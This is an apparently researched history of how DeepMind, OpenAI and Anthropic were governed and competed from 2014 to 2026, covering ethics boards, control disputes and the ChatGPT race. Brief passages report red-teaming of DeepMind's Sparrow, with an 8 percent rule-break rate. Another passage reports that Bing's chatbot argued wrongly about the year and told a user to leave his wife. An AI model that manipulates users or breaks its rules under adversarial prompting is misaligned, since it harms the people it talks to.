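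A contract backed the condition about AGI. Hodson revealed that in the year before the sale, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. One person familiar with the deal said this gave DeepMind solid legal grounds for keeping control. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind wouldn't answer detailed questions about the agreement.

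If the description is accurate, this was a remarkable concession from a buyer. But it applied to AGI, which nobody had built, and an owner could dispute for years whether a particular system qualified. In the meantime, Google could benefit from everything DeepMind invented.

The public couldn't judge the arrangement either. It learned of the board's existence only through a leak to a technology news site. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who its members were or whether they had ever met, according to a *Guardian* article on the website of the Oxford Martin School.

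### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. A longer version of the *Times* investigation, ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), lists several of those present. Google's side was Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The outsiders included Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival.

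DeepMind's founders said they were pressing ahead and knew that the technology carried serious risks. Mustafa Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He expected AI to spread disinformation and replace countless jobs, and he thought the public would blame Google for the losses. He argued that Google would therefore have to share its wealth and help provide a basic income for people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

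The board never met again, and Musk decided that it was a sham. Little came of it because the executives who controlled DeepMind's budget rejected the warning they had just heard, and the outsiders had no say over that budget. The board's one major power concerned a future AGI, which did not yet exist. Neither account of the meeting mentions a decision that the members were supposed to make.

By the end of the year, two of the outsiders, Musk and Hoffman, were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited them in good faith and felt they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Such a board is hard to design because people who know enough about AI to question a lab's leaders, and are rich or prominent enough for the leaders to listen, may also be able to start a rival.

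The sources disagree about when the meeting took place. Isaacson puts it before Musk's conversation with President Obama in May 2015, which would mean Musk had given up on the board well before OpenAI took shape. People familiar with the meeting date it to August, within weeks of a dinner that led to OpenAI's creation. Hassabis's complaint is more plausible if the August date is right, though neither account shows that Musk or Hoffman passed on any technical secrets.

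### Project Mario

The founders next tried to change who controlled DeepMind. Mallaby recounts this effort, known as Project Mario, which went through several versions over the following years.

The first was a nine-member board with three seats for DeepMind, three for Alphabet (the holding company that became Google's parent in 2015) and three for independent members. If the board decided by simple majority, either side would need two of the independents to win a vote against the other. Alphabet owned all of DeepMind and covered its losses, but the other six members could outvote it. By 2016 the plan had reached a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the final contract.

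Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. The LessWrong reviewer thought Pichai came across as somewhat short-sighted about AI in Mallaby's account of the tension between the two men around 2017. The reviewer also thought Google's founders understood AI's potential better but were no longer active enough in the company to offset Pichai's focus on the near term. However, Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) notes that Pichai described AI as the key to Google's future. If he believed that, he had even more reason to keep DeepMind, so he could have refused whether he underrated AGI or took it very seriously.

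The founders then planned to leave. They wanted to raise $5 billion, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. He was one of the two guests whose support for OpenAI had angered Hassabis, so his offer suggests how few people could fund a lab on this scale. DeepMind lost £282 million (about $360 million) in 2017. At that rate $5 billion would have lasted nearly 14 years, but an independent lab would have needed its own compute, and larger models would have used up the money much faster.

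Leaving would also have been difficult. Because Google owned the company, the founders had no obvious right to the code or the data centres, though they could take their reputations and perhaps their colleagues. According to ABS News Service's version of the *Times* report, they tried to break away in 2017. Google responded by raising the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

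Another version would have made DeepMind a "global interest company". This was not a standard legal form, and the name suggests a duty to the world as well as to shareholders. The founders had considered a structure used by nonprofits because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds that the options included a partial spinout from Google.

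The terms discussed in 2018, for a deal that later collapsed, included $15 billion over a decade. That averages $1.5 billion a year, about four times what DeepMind lost in 2017. The founders were asking for much more money while also seeking far less supervision, which a listed company would have to explain to its shareholders.

Waiting also did Google little harm, because it kept DeepMind, the research and the right to say no while the talks continued. DeepMind's founders had some leverage, mainly the loyalty of their staff and the good publicity the lab brought Google. Hodson thought this loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power, since Google would rather have the researchers work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But the threat of losing them was convincing only if they were willing to leave, and Google could pay them to stay. A source close to the company also said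 that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale.

In late April 2021, seven years after the sale, Hassabis told employees on a video call that the talks over a more independent structure had formally ended. The founders had originally asked for independent overseers, and later for a board on which Alphabet would be in the minority. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how it was applied.

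### How an owner overrules a promise

In 2016 Suleyman set up a health care division at DeepMind to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. He also created an independent panel of prominent people from British medicine and technology to review the division's work.

One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was closer to window dressing than real oversight. Several people told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, an outside member of a company's board, and that Suleyman scoffed at the request. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended the arrangement by pointing out that members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. Suleyman had pushed harder than DeepMind's other leaders for Google to accept an ethics board,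 but if the account of Bracken's request is true, he was unwilling to give outsiders similar power over his own division.

In November 2018 Google announced a health division, and five days later news broke that DeepMind's health team would join it. The partner hospitals had only three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that using Streams as a Google service didn't allow Google to use patient data for other products. It also said everyone involved had agreed that combining the teams made sense. The panel could embarrass the company by speaking freely, but this didn't stop the transfer.

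Google had a reasonable case throughout. It had paid at least $600 million for DeepMind and kept covering its losses when few other investors would have. In 2017 DeepMind earned £54 million from other Alphabet companies and spent £200 million on staff alone. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had interfered little with the lab outside its health business. Pichai's duty was to Alphabet's shareholders, who had never agreed to fund a foundation for the good of humanity.

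It is also unclear whether an independent DeepMind would have been safer for the public. On the proposed board, the founders would have needed the support of only two independent members to get their way, and somebody would have had to choose those members. A lab that answers only to its founders and a few people they trust faces less commercial pressure, but fewer people can stop it. Google at least had to answer to regulators, investors and the press. The founders' strongest argument was the narrower one that a company selling advertising and cloud services shouldn't alone decide what happens to AGI.

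For several years Google had little reason to make a decision about DeepMind. The lab brought it prestige, the losses were small by Google's standards, and no rival's AI threatened its main business. That changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The following April, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Common ownership of the two labs had once looked like a way to avoid a race, but Google was now using it to compete more effectively.

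The promise about military use, the founders' first condition, also weakened, and by April 2026 little of it seemed to remain. Google publicly pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but removed the pledge in February 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models, which Google DeepMind makes, in classified systems for any government work that the law allows. Over 580 of Google's staff, some of them senior researchers at DeepMind, asked Pichai to reconsider.

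Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 and became its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he told staff AGI felt close and he wanted time to focus on "the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from California and reports directly to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Even if it does, Google still has the power to end that autonomy, which the founders had spent years trying to prevent.

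### Whether it could have worked

DeepMind could perhaps have avoided selling to Google. The LessWrong reviewer argues that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. They did, but much of it came from large technology companies, and investors had by then seen what AI could do. DeepMind would have needed the money years earlier. Musk was willing to buy the company in 2014, but selling to him would also have ended its independence.

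Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer is unconvinced and blames particular people, especially Musk and OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman, whose reasons for competing with DeepMind seemed to have nothing to do with China. The reviewer also points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have cooperated on nuclear weapons. This argument shows that the founders had choices, but not that one lab could have kept everyone else out, since Facebook and Baidu were already paying for AI research before either Musk or Altman founded a lab.

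DeepMind's technical lead was also less secure than it looked. Around 2019 the lab underestimated how much AI would improve from larger models, more data and more compute alone. *Book review* reports that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's approach as brute force, and that DeepMind fell behind for a while. A secluded team of the best scientists could just as easily have backed the wrong method. Without competitors, it might have lost little and safety researchers might have gained time, but DeepMind's mistake gave OpenAI a chance to get ahead.

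By the time Google and DeepMind discussed the $15 billion, DeepMind's original hope of being the one lab was therefore out of reach. Becoming a global interest company might have made DeepMind more careful and less dependent on Google's profits, but it would still have been one lab among several, with no authority over the others.

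## OpenAI and Anthropic: rivals founded in the name of safety, 2015 to 2021

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he suggested, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in young startups, and he asked whether it should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the researchers could earn as much as people at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

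The exchange is public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, the lab that grew out of it. A forum post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, collects messages from the court documents and OpenAI's website. On 24 June, Altman sent Musk an outline of the lab's mission and governance, and Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. People familiar with the meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX remember it taking place that August. If they are right, Musk had agreed to the outline of a competitor before he met Hassabis there, which means he didn't get the idea at the meeting but makes Hassabis's anger easier to understand.

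### The case against one lab

Altman's outline called for the lab to create the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, because he thought the safest future was one in which many people held the technology. These aims were hard to combine, since the lab would have to hold a great deal of power before it could spread it widely. Five people would govern the lab: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. OpenAI never had this board, but the tension between the two aims remained.

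Musk worried more about who would win. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he told his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He didn't explain the phrase, but it resembles the singleton idea that Hassabis shared, although Hassabis had imagined a research centre working alone and Musk seems to have imagined a ruler.

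In a reply to a magazine's fact-checker that March, Brockman argued for having several holders of AGI. If many agents have about the same capabilities, he wrote, they can keep any one bad actor in check. He called this the most promising path but added that OpenAI didn't have all the answers. The argument works only if the agents stay roughly equal and defence is about as easy as attack. A thousand well-behaved AI systems might be little help against one that could release a deadly virus before the others noticed. Bostrom thought such mutual restraint was a weak reason to encourage competition.

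An early critic, whose name the court documents leave out, warned Musk in January 2016 that giving AI away could make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, then described how this could happen in a "hard takeoff", a sudden and very rapid rise in an AI system's abilities. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever accepted that OpenAI should share less as AGI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that openness was useful for recruiting for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup".

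Within three weeks of the launch, the founders had privately accepted that a small group might have to develop AGI in secret and share only the benefits. This was close to what Hassabis had in mind, and differed mainly in who would be in charge.

### Why a nonprofit needed investors

At first OpenAI and DeepMind competed for people. On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000 the next day. Musk had also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, which he thought would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

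By 2017 compute had become the larger problem, and Sutskever explained why in a June update to Musk. Big clusters had once let a company run many experiments at once but couldn't speed up a single large one, so a university lab could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, which could be 100 times larger and take about as long as before. Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

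In July he asked to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips on which labs train AI, to 5,000. He put the cost at up to $12 million for the equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run it over the next year. A charity with rich donors could afford that, but he expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially every year. He estimated that Google Brain already had about 100,000 such chips. In the same message, he proposed that OpenAI, whose founders had set out to prevent one lab from getting far ahead, "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly by getting exclusive access to a startup's new chips.

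Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that summer that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Under Brockman's plan, OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company developing AI and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at an unknown later date. The lab meant to counter DeepMind might then have ended up as part of a single national project. Brockman wrote the plan after Musk sent him an article about China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

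### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders then had to decide who would control the company. Responding to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said he had demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. OpenAI was defending itself in court, but messages from the time support much of its account. An exchange between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, put the share he wanted at 50 to 60 percent.

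Musk described his proposal differently, writing on 13 September 2017 that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four of the seven initial directors, a majority, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would fill the other three seats. Musk expected the board to grow to about 16, which would reduce his share to a quarter. But under his rules a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's appointees could therefore have stopped the growth that was supposed to dilute his power, although the other founders could have stopped it too.

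A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email called "Honest Thoughts". They wanted to work with Musk so much that they were willing to give up shares and make themselves easy to fire. But they had realised that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that control, but they doubted he would give it up, because he insisted on being chief executive even though he hated the job. He had also said that their power to leave would restrain him. They answered that the threat to leave would lose its force once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter far more than any individual.

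They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. It therefore made no sense to them to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. According to Zilis, Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and was taking ten days away to think.

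The argument in "Honest Thoughts" applies to any founder, company or government that runs a single AGI project, not just Musk, because a promise to give up control later is hardest to keep when control has become most valuable. Adding a second lab only partly solves the problem. The labs can restrain each other, but someone still has to prevent one person from taking over within each lab.

### Falling behind Google

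On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI work at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of the papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

Brockman's answer combined restraint with rapid expansion. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and wanted the lab to try its best to remain a nonprofit. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. He also wanted custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 employees by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017.

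Karpathy's reply to Musk was less hopeful. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and Alphabet had earned about $20 billion that year, so it could easily afford to continue. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI's funding could never reach that scale. He warned that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance immediately and apply it with far more compute. He thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and use the profits from self-driving cars to pay for AI research.

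Musk agreed, though he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google. OpenAI's staff didn't want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December he said OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

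OpenAI had considered selling digital tokens to raise money, but some of its safety team worried about unintended effects and Musk rejected the plan. In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company instead. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Musk that the investors understood they should never expect a profit, and that OpenAI was already discussing a multibillion-dollar investment.

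### The promise to stop and assist

After Musk left and before the investors arrived, OpenAI published a Charter that included an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but it wrote that a typical trigger might be a rival with a "better-than-even chance" of succeeding within two years.

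The clause was meant to get the main benefit of a single project without starting with one. Several labs would explore different methods, and the runner-up would join the leader near the end, when haste would be most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' model illustrates the possible effect. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is at its maximum. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the second lab drops out, the lead grows to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. The chance would fall further if the second lab's researchers and chips made the leader more capable.

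A lab that regards its rival's success as a disaster would never willingly stop competing and help that rival. It therefore made sense for OpenAI to promise this only to rivals whose values it shared, and to do so years ahead, before anyone knew who would be second. Bostrom had recommended early collaboration for much the same reason.

But nearly all the conditions require judgement, and OpenAI named nobody else to judge whether they had been met. It didn't define "value-aligned". The trigger is a forecast about technology that a rival may be keeping secret, and the words "typical" and "might" allow OpenAI to use a different trigger. OpenAI would also have to conclude that it was losing, which its leaders are unlikely to do if it is a close second. The promise bound only OpenAI, so no other lab had to help if OpenAI was the careful lab in front.

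In the draft announcement of its capped-profit company, OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher, had argued for this commitment and made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested later in 2019. According to Tech Brew, which draws on Amodei's notes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

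OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. It came closest to a merger in November 2023, after its board fired Altman and discussed combining with Anthropic, which Amodei had founded by then. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic was initially excited about the idea, which could have put Amodei in charge of both labs. Sutskever said the talks collapsed because of practical obstacles. He also said that board member Helen Toner had suggested the merger, which she disputed, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The talks began because the board had lost confidence in Altman, not because it thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

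### What became of the clause by 2026

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause and the cap on investors' returns as two ways the company's structure encouraged a good outcome. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI remove the cap in October 2025, when the company restructured and Microsoft's stake was worth $135 billion. The clause survived along with the rest of the Charter, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring.

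In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that left out the Charter's conditional promise to stop competing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that no lab can ensure a good future alone, and that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This could cover a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Desmarais (2026) noted the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. The Charter was still on its website that month, so OpenAI had not withdrawn the promise.

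By late 2026 one could reasonably ask whether the trigger had been met. Anthropic led a widely used index of AI models, and many people in the industry thought AGI was less than two years away. But OpenAI's leaders were already speaking of AGI's arrival, and if OpenAI had built it, no rival could build it first. Stopping would also have achieved less than in 2018, because Google was close behind and OpenAI's withdrawal would not have left a single leading project. If the third lab in the example above has a capability of 0.75 instead of 0.5, the second lab's withdrawal lowers the chance of disaster only from 90 to 85 percent.

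### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also had a senior role at OpenAI, left in 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues. Amodei has denied that he left because he opposed selling AI or because of the Microsoft deal, though the discovery about Microsoft's veto suggests the deal as an obvious motive. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had been involved in commercialising GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and that his concern was how a lab should do it. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to carry out one's own.

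The two accounts are compatible, since a person can accept that a lab needs investors and still lose trust in how its leaders deal with them. Anthropic's founders later argued that a careful lab at the frontier could lead its rivals to adopt better safety practices, a dynamic they called a "race to the top".

It is still striking that the person who had fought hardest for OpenAI's promise to merge with a careful rival left to start one. The new company was an obvious candidate for that merger, and it also added another lab to the field.

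### Musk's lawsuit

In October 2022 Musk texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion after he had provided most of its early money. He called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had seen no alternative to changing its structure because it needed so much capital. Musk started xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year.

*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk sought $150 billion and lost in May 2026. The case's main contribution to this history was the founders' emails and Sutskever's testimony. Musk had suggested a standard company with a parallel nonprofit as early as November 2015, and in 2017 he negotiated for control of a for-profit. This evidence doesn't support a simple story in which OpenAI betrayed a founder who wanted it to stay a charity. But a year before OpenAI's leaders created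 the capped-profit company, they had told Musk they would try their best to remain a nonprofit. The jury was deciding Musk's claims, so its verdict doesn't settle whether founding OpenAI made AI safer.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more effect on OpenAI's structure than Musk's suit did. OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) credits pressure from the two attorneys general for the change of plan. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit kept control of the new company. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) had attributed changes in its structure partly to "intense competition from for-profit companies". OpenAI was therefore citing competition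 as a reason to loosen arrangements that its founders had designed to protect it from competitive pressure.

### Whether the new labs created the race

Fear of one lab's leaders contributed to the founding of the next. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google and DeepMind with AGI, the Amodeis left OpenAI to pursue their own vision, and Musk started xAI after falling out with the people he had funded. By 2026 Altman himself was criticising the ambition behind this. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* describes a blog post, written after an alleged arson attack on his home, in which he blamed the "totalizing philosophy" of wanting to be the one to control AGI and proposed sharing the technology widely, much as he had in 2015.

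The founders argue in their defence that the race would have come anyway, and good evidence supports part of this. Facebook and Baidu were paying for their own research, Google had far more chips than OpenAI, and the Chinese government had announced its ambitions by 2017. Karpathy also thought that compute and data drove progress more than new algorithms did, because the core methods had changed little since the 1990s. If he was right, any company with enough money could eventually have followed the same path.

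But Altman's premise in 2015 was only that someone would build AI. The danger also depends on how soon they build it and how close their rivals are. OpenAI bid up salaries from its first day and shared methods that DeepMind used. In July 2017 Sutskever proudly reported that DeepMind had built on one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run over obstacles, a small example of what Karpathy warned about six months later. Altman's reasoning also tends to be self-fulfilling. If every founder who distrusts the existing labs decides that AI is coming anyway and starts another lab, the race becomes closer, and the next founder has more reason to think it can't be stopped.

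Anthropic's case is somewhat different because OpenAI had already shown by 2021 how much language models improved with scale, so Anthropic's founders didn't have to reveal that approach to anyone. But they split one team into two that knew a great deal about each other, which Armstrong and colleagues had warned against. In Gan's model, adding a third lab also makes catastrophe more likely.

The Amodeis could have stayed and tried to change OpenAI from within. DeepMind's founders had spent years trying that at Google and had got very little. Anthropic's founders may have been right that they would have more influence over a lab of their own, even though starting one gave OpenAI and Google another reason to hurry.

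## ChatGPT and the scramble to answer it, 2022 to 2023

In the autumn of 2022, Google, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a chatbot, but none had opened its best one to the public. Each had its own reasons for waiting, and they had no agreement to do so.

Google's researchers built a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and announced its successor, LaMDA, a year later. Two of the engineers involved, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public release. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, executives refused because the program fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness, and both men left to found their own chatbot company. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees in December 2022 that such models made things up and might tell a user that elephants lay the largest eggs. People relied on Google for correct answers, so it had more reputation to lose than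 a startup. Caution also suited its business, because Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered the question would leave less room for them.

DeepMind described its chatbot, Sparrow, in a research paper that September. Sparrow searched the web for evidence and had to follow rules, such as not pretending to be human. When people asked it factual questions, it gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence 78 percent of the time. People who tried to trick it into breaking a rule succeeded 8 percent of the time. DeepMind could reasonably consider these good research results and still not want to release Sparrow to millions of people.

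Meta's experience was discouraging too. Its chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and in November the company withdrew Galactica, a program that wrote scientific text, after three days because it produced false research.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The company began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. NDTV reported that Dario Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thought the delay had probably given the world a few more months and lost Anthropic the lead among consumers.

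Waiting to release a product may also have been easier for Anthropic than for a more commercial lab. Co-founder Benjamin Mann recalled in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), an interview transcript, that he had to convince the whole company it needed a product and couldn't just do research.

A 2023 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treated Anthropic's delay as a "costly signal", an action that shows sincerity because the sender loses something by taking it. Anthropic would later lose business. But a signal can calm a rival only if the rival notices and believes it, and Anthropic published *Core views* more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

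### Why OpenAI went first

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told employees to release a chatbot within two weeks. The order confused some of them, because GPT-4, a much better model, was nearly ready and OpenAI planned to release it early in 2023 with several chatbots. Kevin Roose reported this in a *New York Times* column, reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023). Roose's sources said some executives feared that rivals would upstage them with their own chatbots, and also thought that users' reactions to an older model would help improve the new one.

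According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, as described in *Book review*, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's staff had heard, correctly, that Anthropic was developing one. These accounts agree that OpenAI set its deadline out of fear of competitors, but the claim about an imminent Anthropic release comes mainly from Mallaby.

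Other accounts put less weight on competition. *Forbes* reported in February 2023, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion became popular. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman said of the chatbot. techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) describes a debate over whether to wait for GPT-4 and whether to limit the chatbot to meetings, writing or coding, a limit the co-founder John Schulman opposed. Gizmodo called the launch a desperate move after technical trouble with GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with Roose's report that GPT-4 was almost finished.

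Most of this is consistent. An OpenAI manager told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, that work on what became ChatGPT began in the summer of 2022, so a rumour in November could not have started it. The rumour could still explain why the company revived a shelved project and allowed only two weeks for it.

If Mallaby is right, the stag hunt explains why Anthropic's restraint failed. Holding back makes sense only while a lab is confident enough that its rival will do the same, and a rumour can destroy that confidence even if the rival's plans haven't changed. Anthropic had no way to prove its intentions to OpenAI, which couldn't check them itself.

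### Thirty million users

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Its leaders presented it as a "low-key research preview", and some employees didn't know it had launched, according to Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one*. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, later said that the directors learned about the launch from Twitter.

A million people signed up for ChatGPT in five days. When Brockman soon tweeted that the number had reached two million, Altman asked him to delete the post because he thought it was unwise to advertise such rapid growth. After two months, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to Roose's sources. By comparison, Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

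A higher figure, 100 million users in two months, is better known. It came from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered Roose's number much more reliable. OODA Loop noted that by November 2023 OpenAI itself was reporting about 100 million users a week.

The service was also expensive to run. Altman said an average conversation cost "single-digit cents", which probably came to millions of dollars a week. Microsoft agreed in January to invest a reported $10 billion more, and OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February.

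### The rivals' answers

By 21 December 2022, Google's management had declared a "code red". The company moved people onto chatbot projects and created a "green lane", a faster route through its internal safety and ethics reviews. LaMDA's weaknesses had not changed since November, but Google now had a competitor with millions of users.

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA that selected testers would try first. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. After the mistake became public on 8 February, Alphabet's shares fell almost 8 percent, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Investors were punishing Google for the kind of error that had made it hesitate, but they also seemed worried that it was falling behind, so the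 fall gave Google reason both to hurry and to be careful. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

On 7 February, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. "I want people to know that we made them dance," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge*, referring to Google. He told the *Financial Times* that Google had to defend all its search profits, while anything Microsoft won in search would be extra. Microsoft therefore had little reason to wait, like the trailing side in Roussel and colleagues' model.

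Bing's chatbot soon argued with a user about what year it was, and it told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. The model turned out to be an early version of GPT-4, so the public had access to it five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name with a long report on its risks. OpenAI's care over its own release did little to protect people who were already using the model through Microsoft.

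Demis Hassabis had once hoped to work without rivals. Five months after ChatGPT's launch, he told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Google put him in charge of its combined AI labs in April 2023, and their first joint family of models, Gemini, came out that December.

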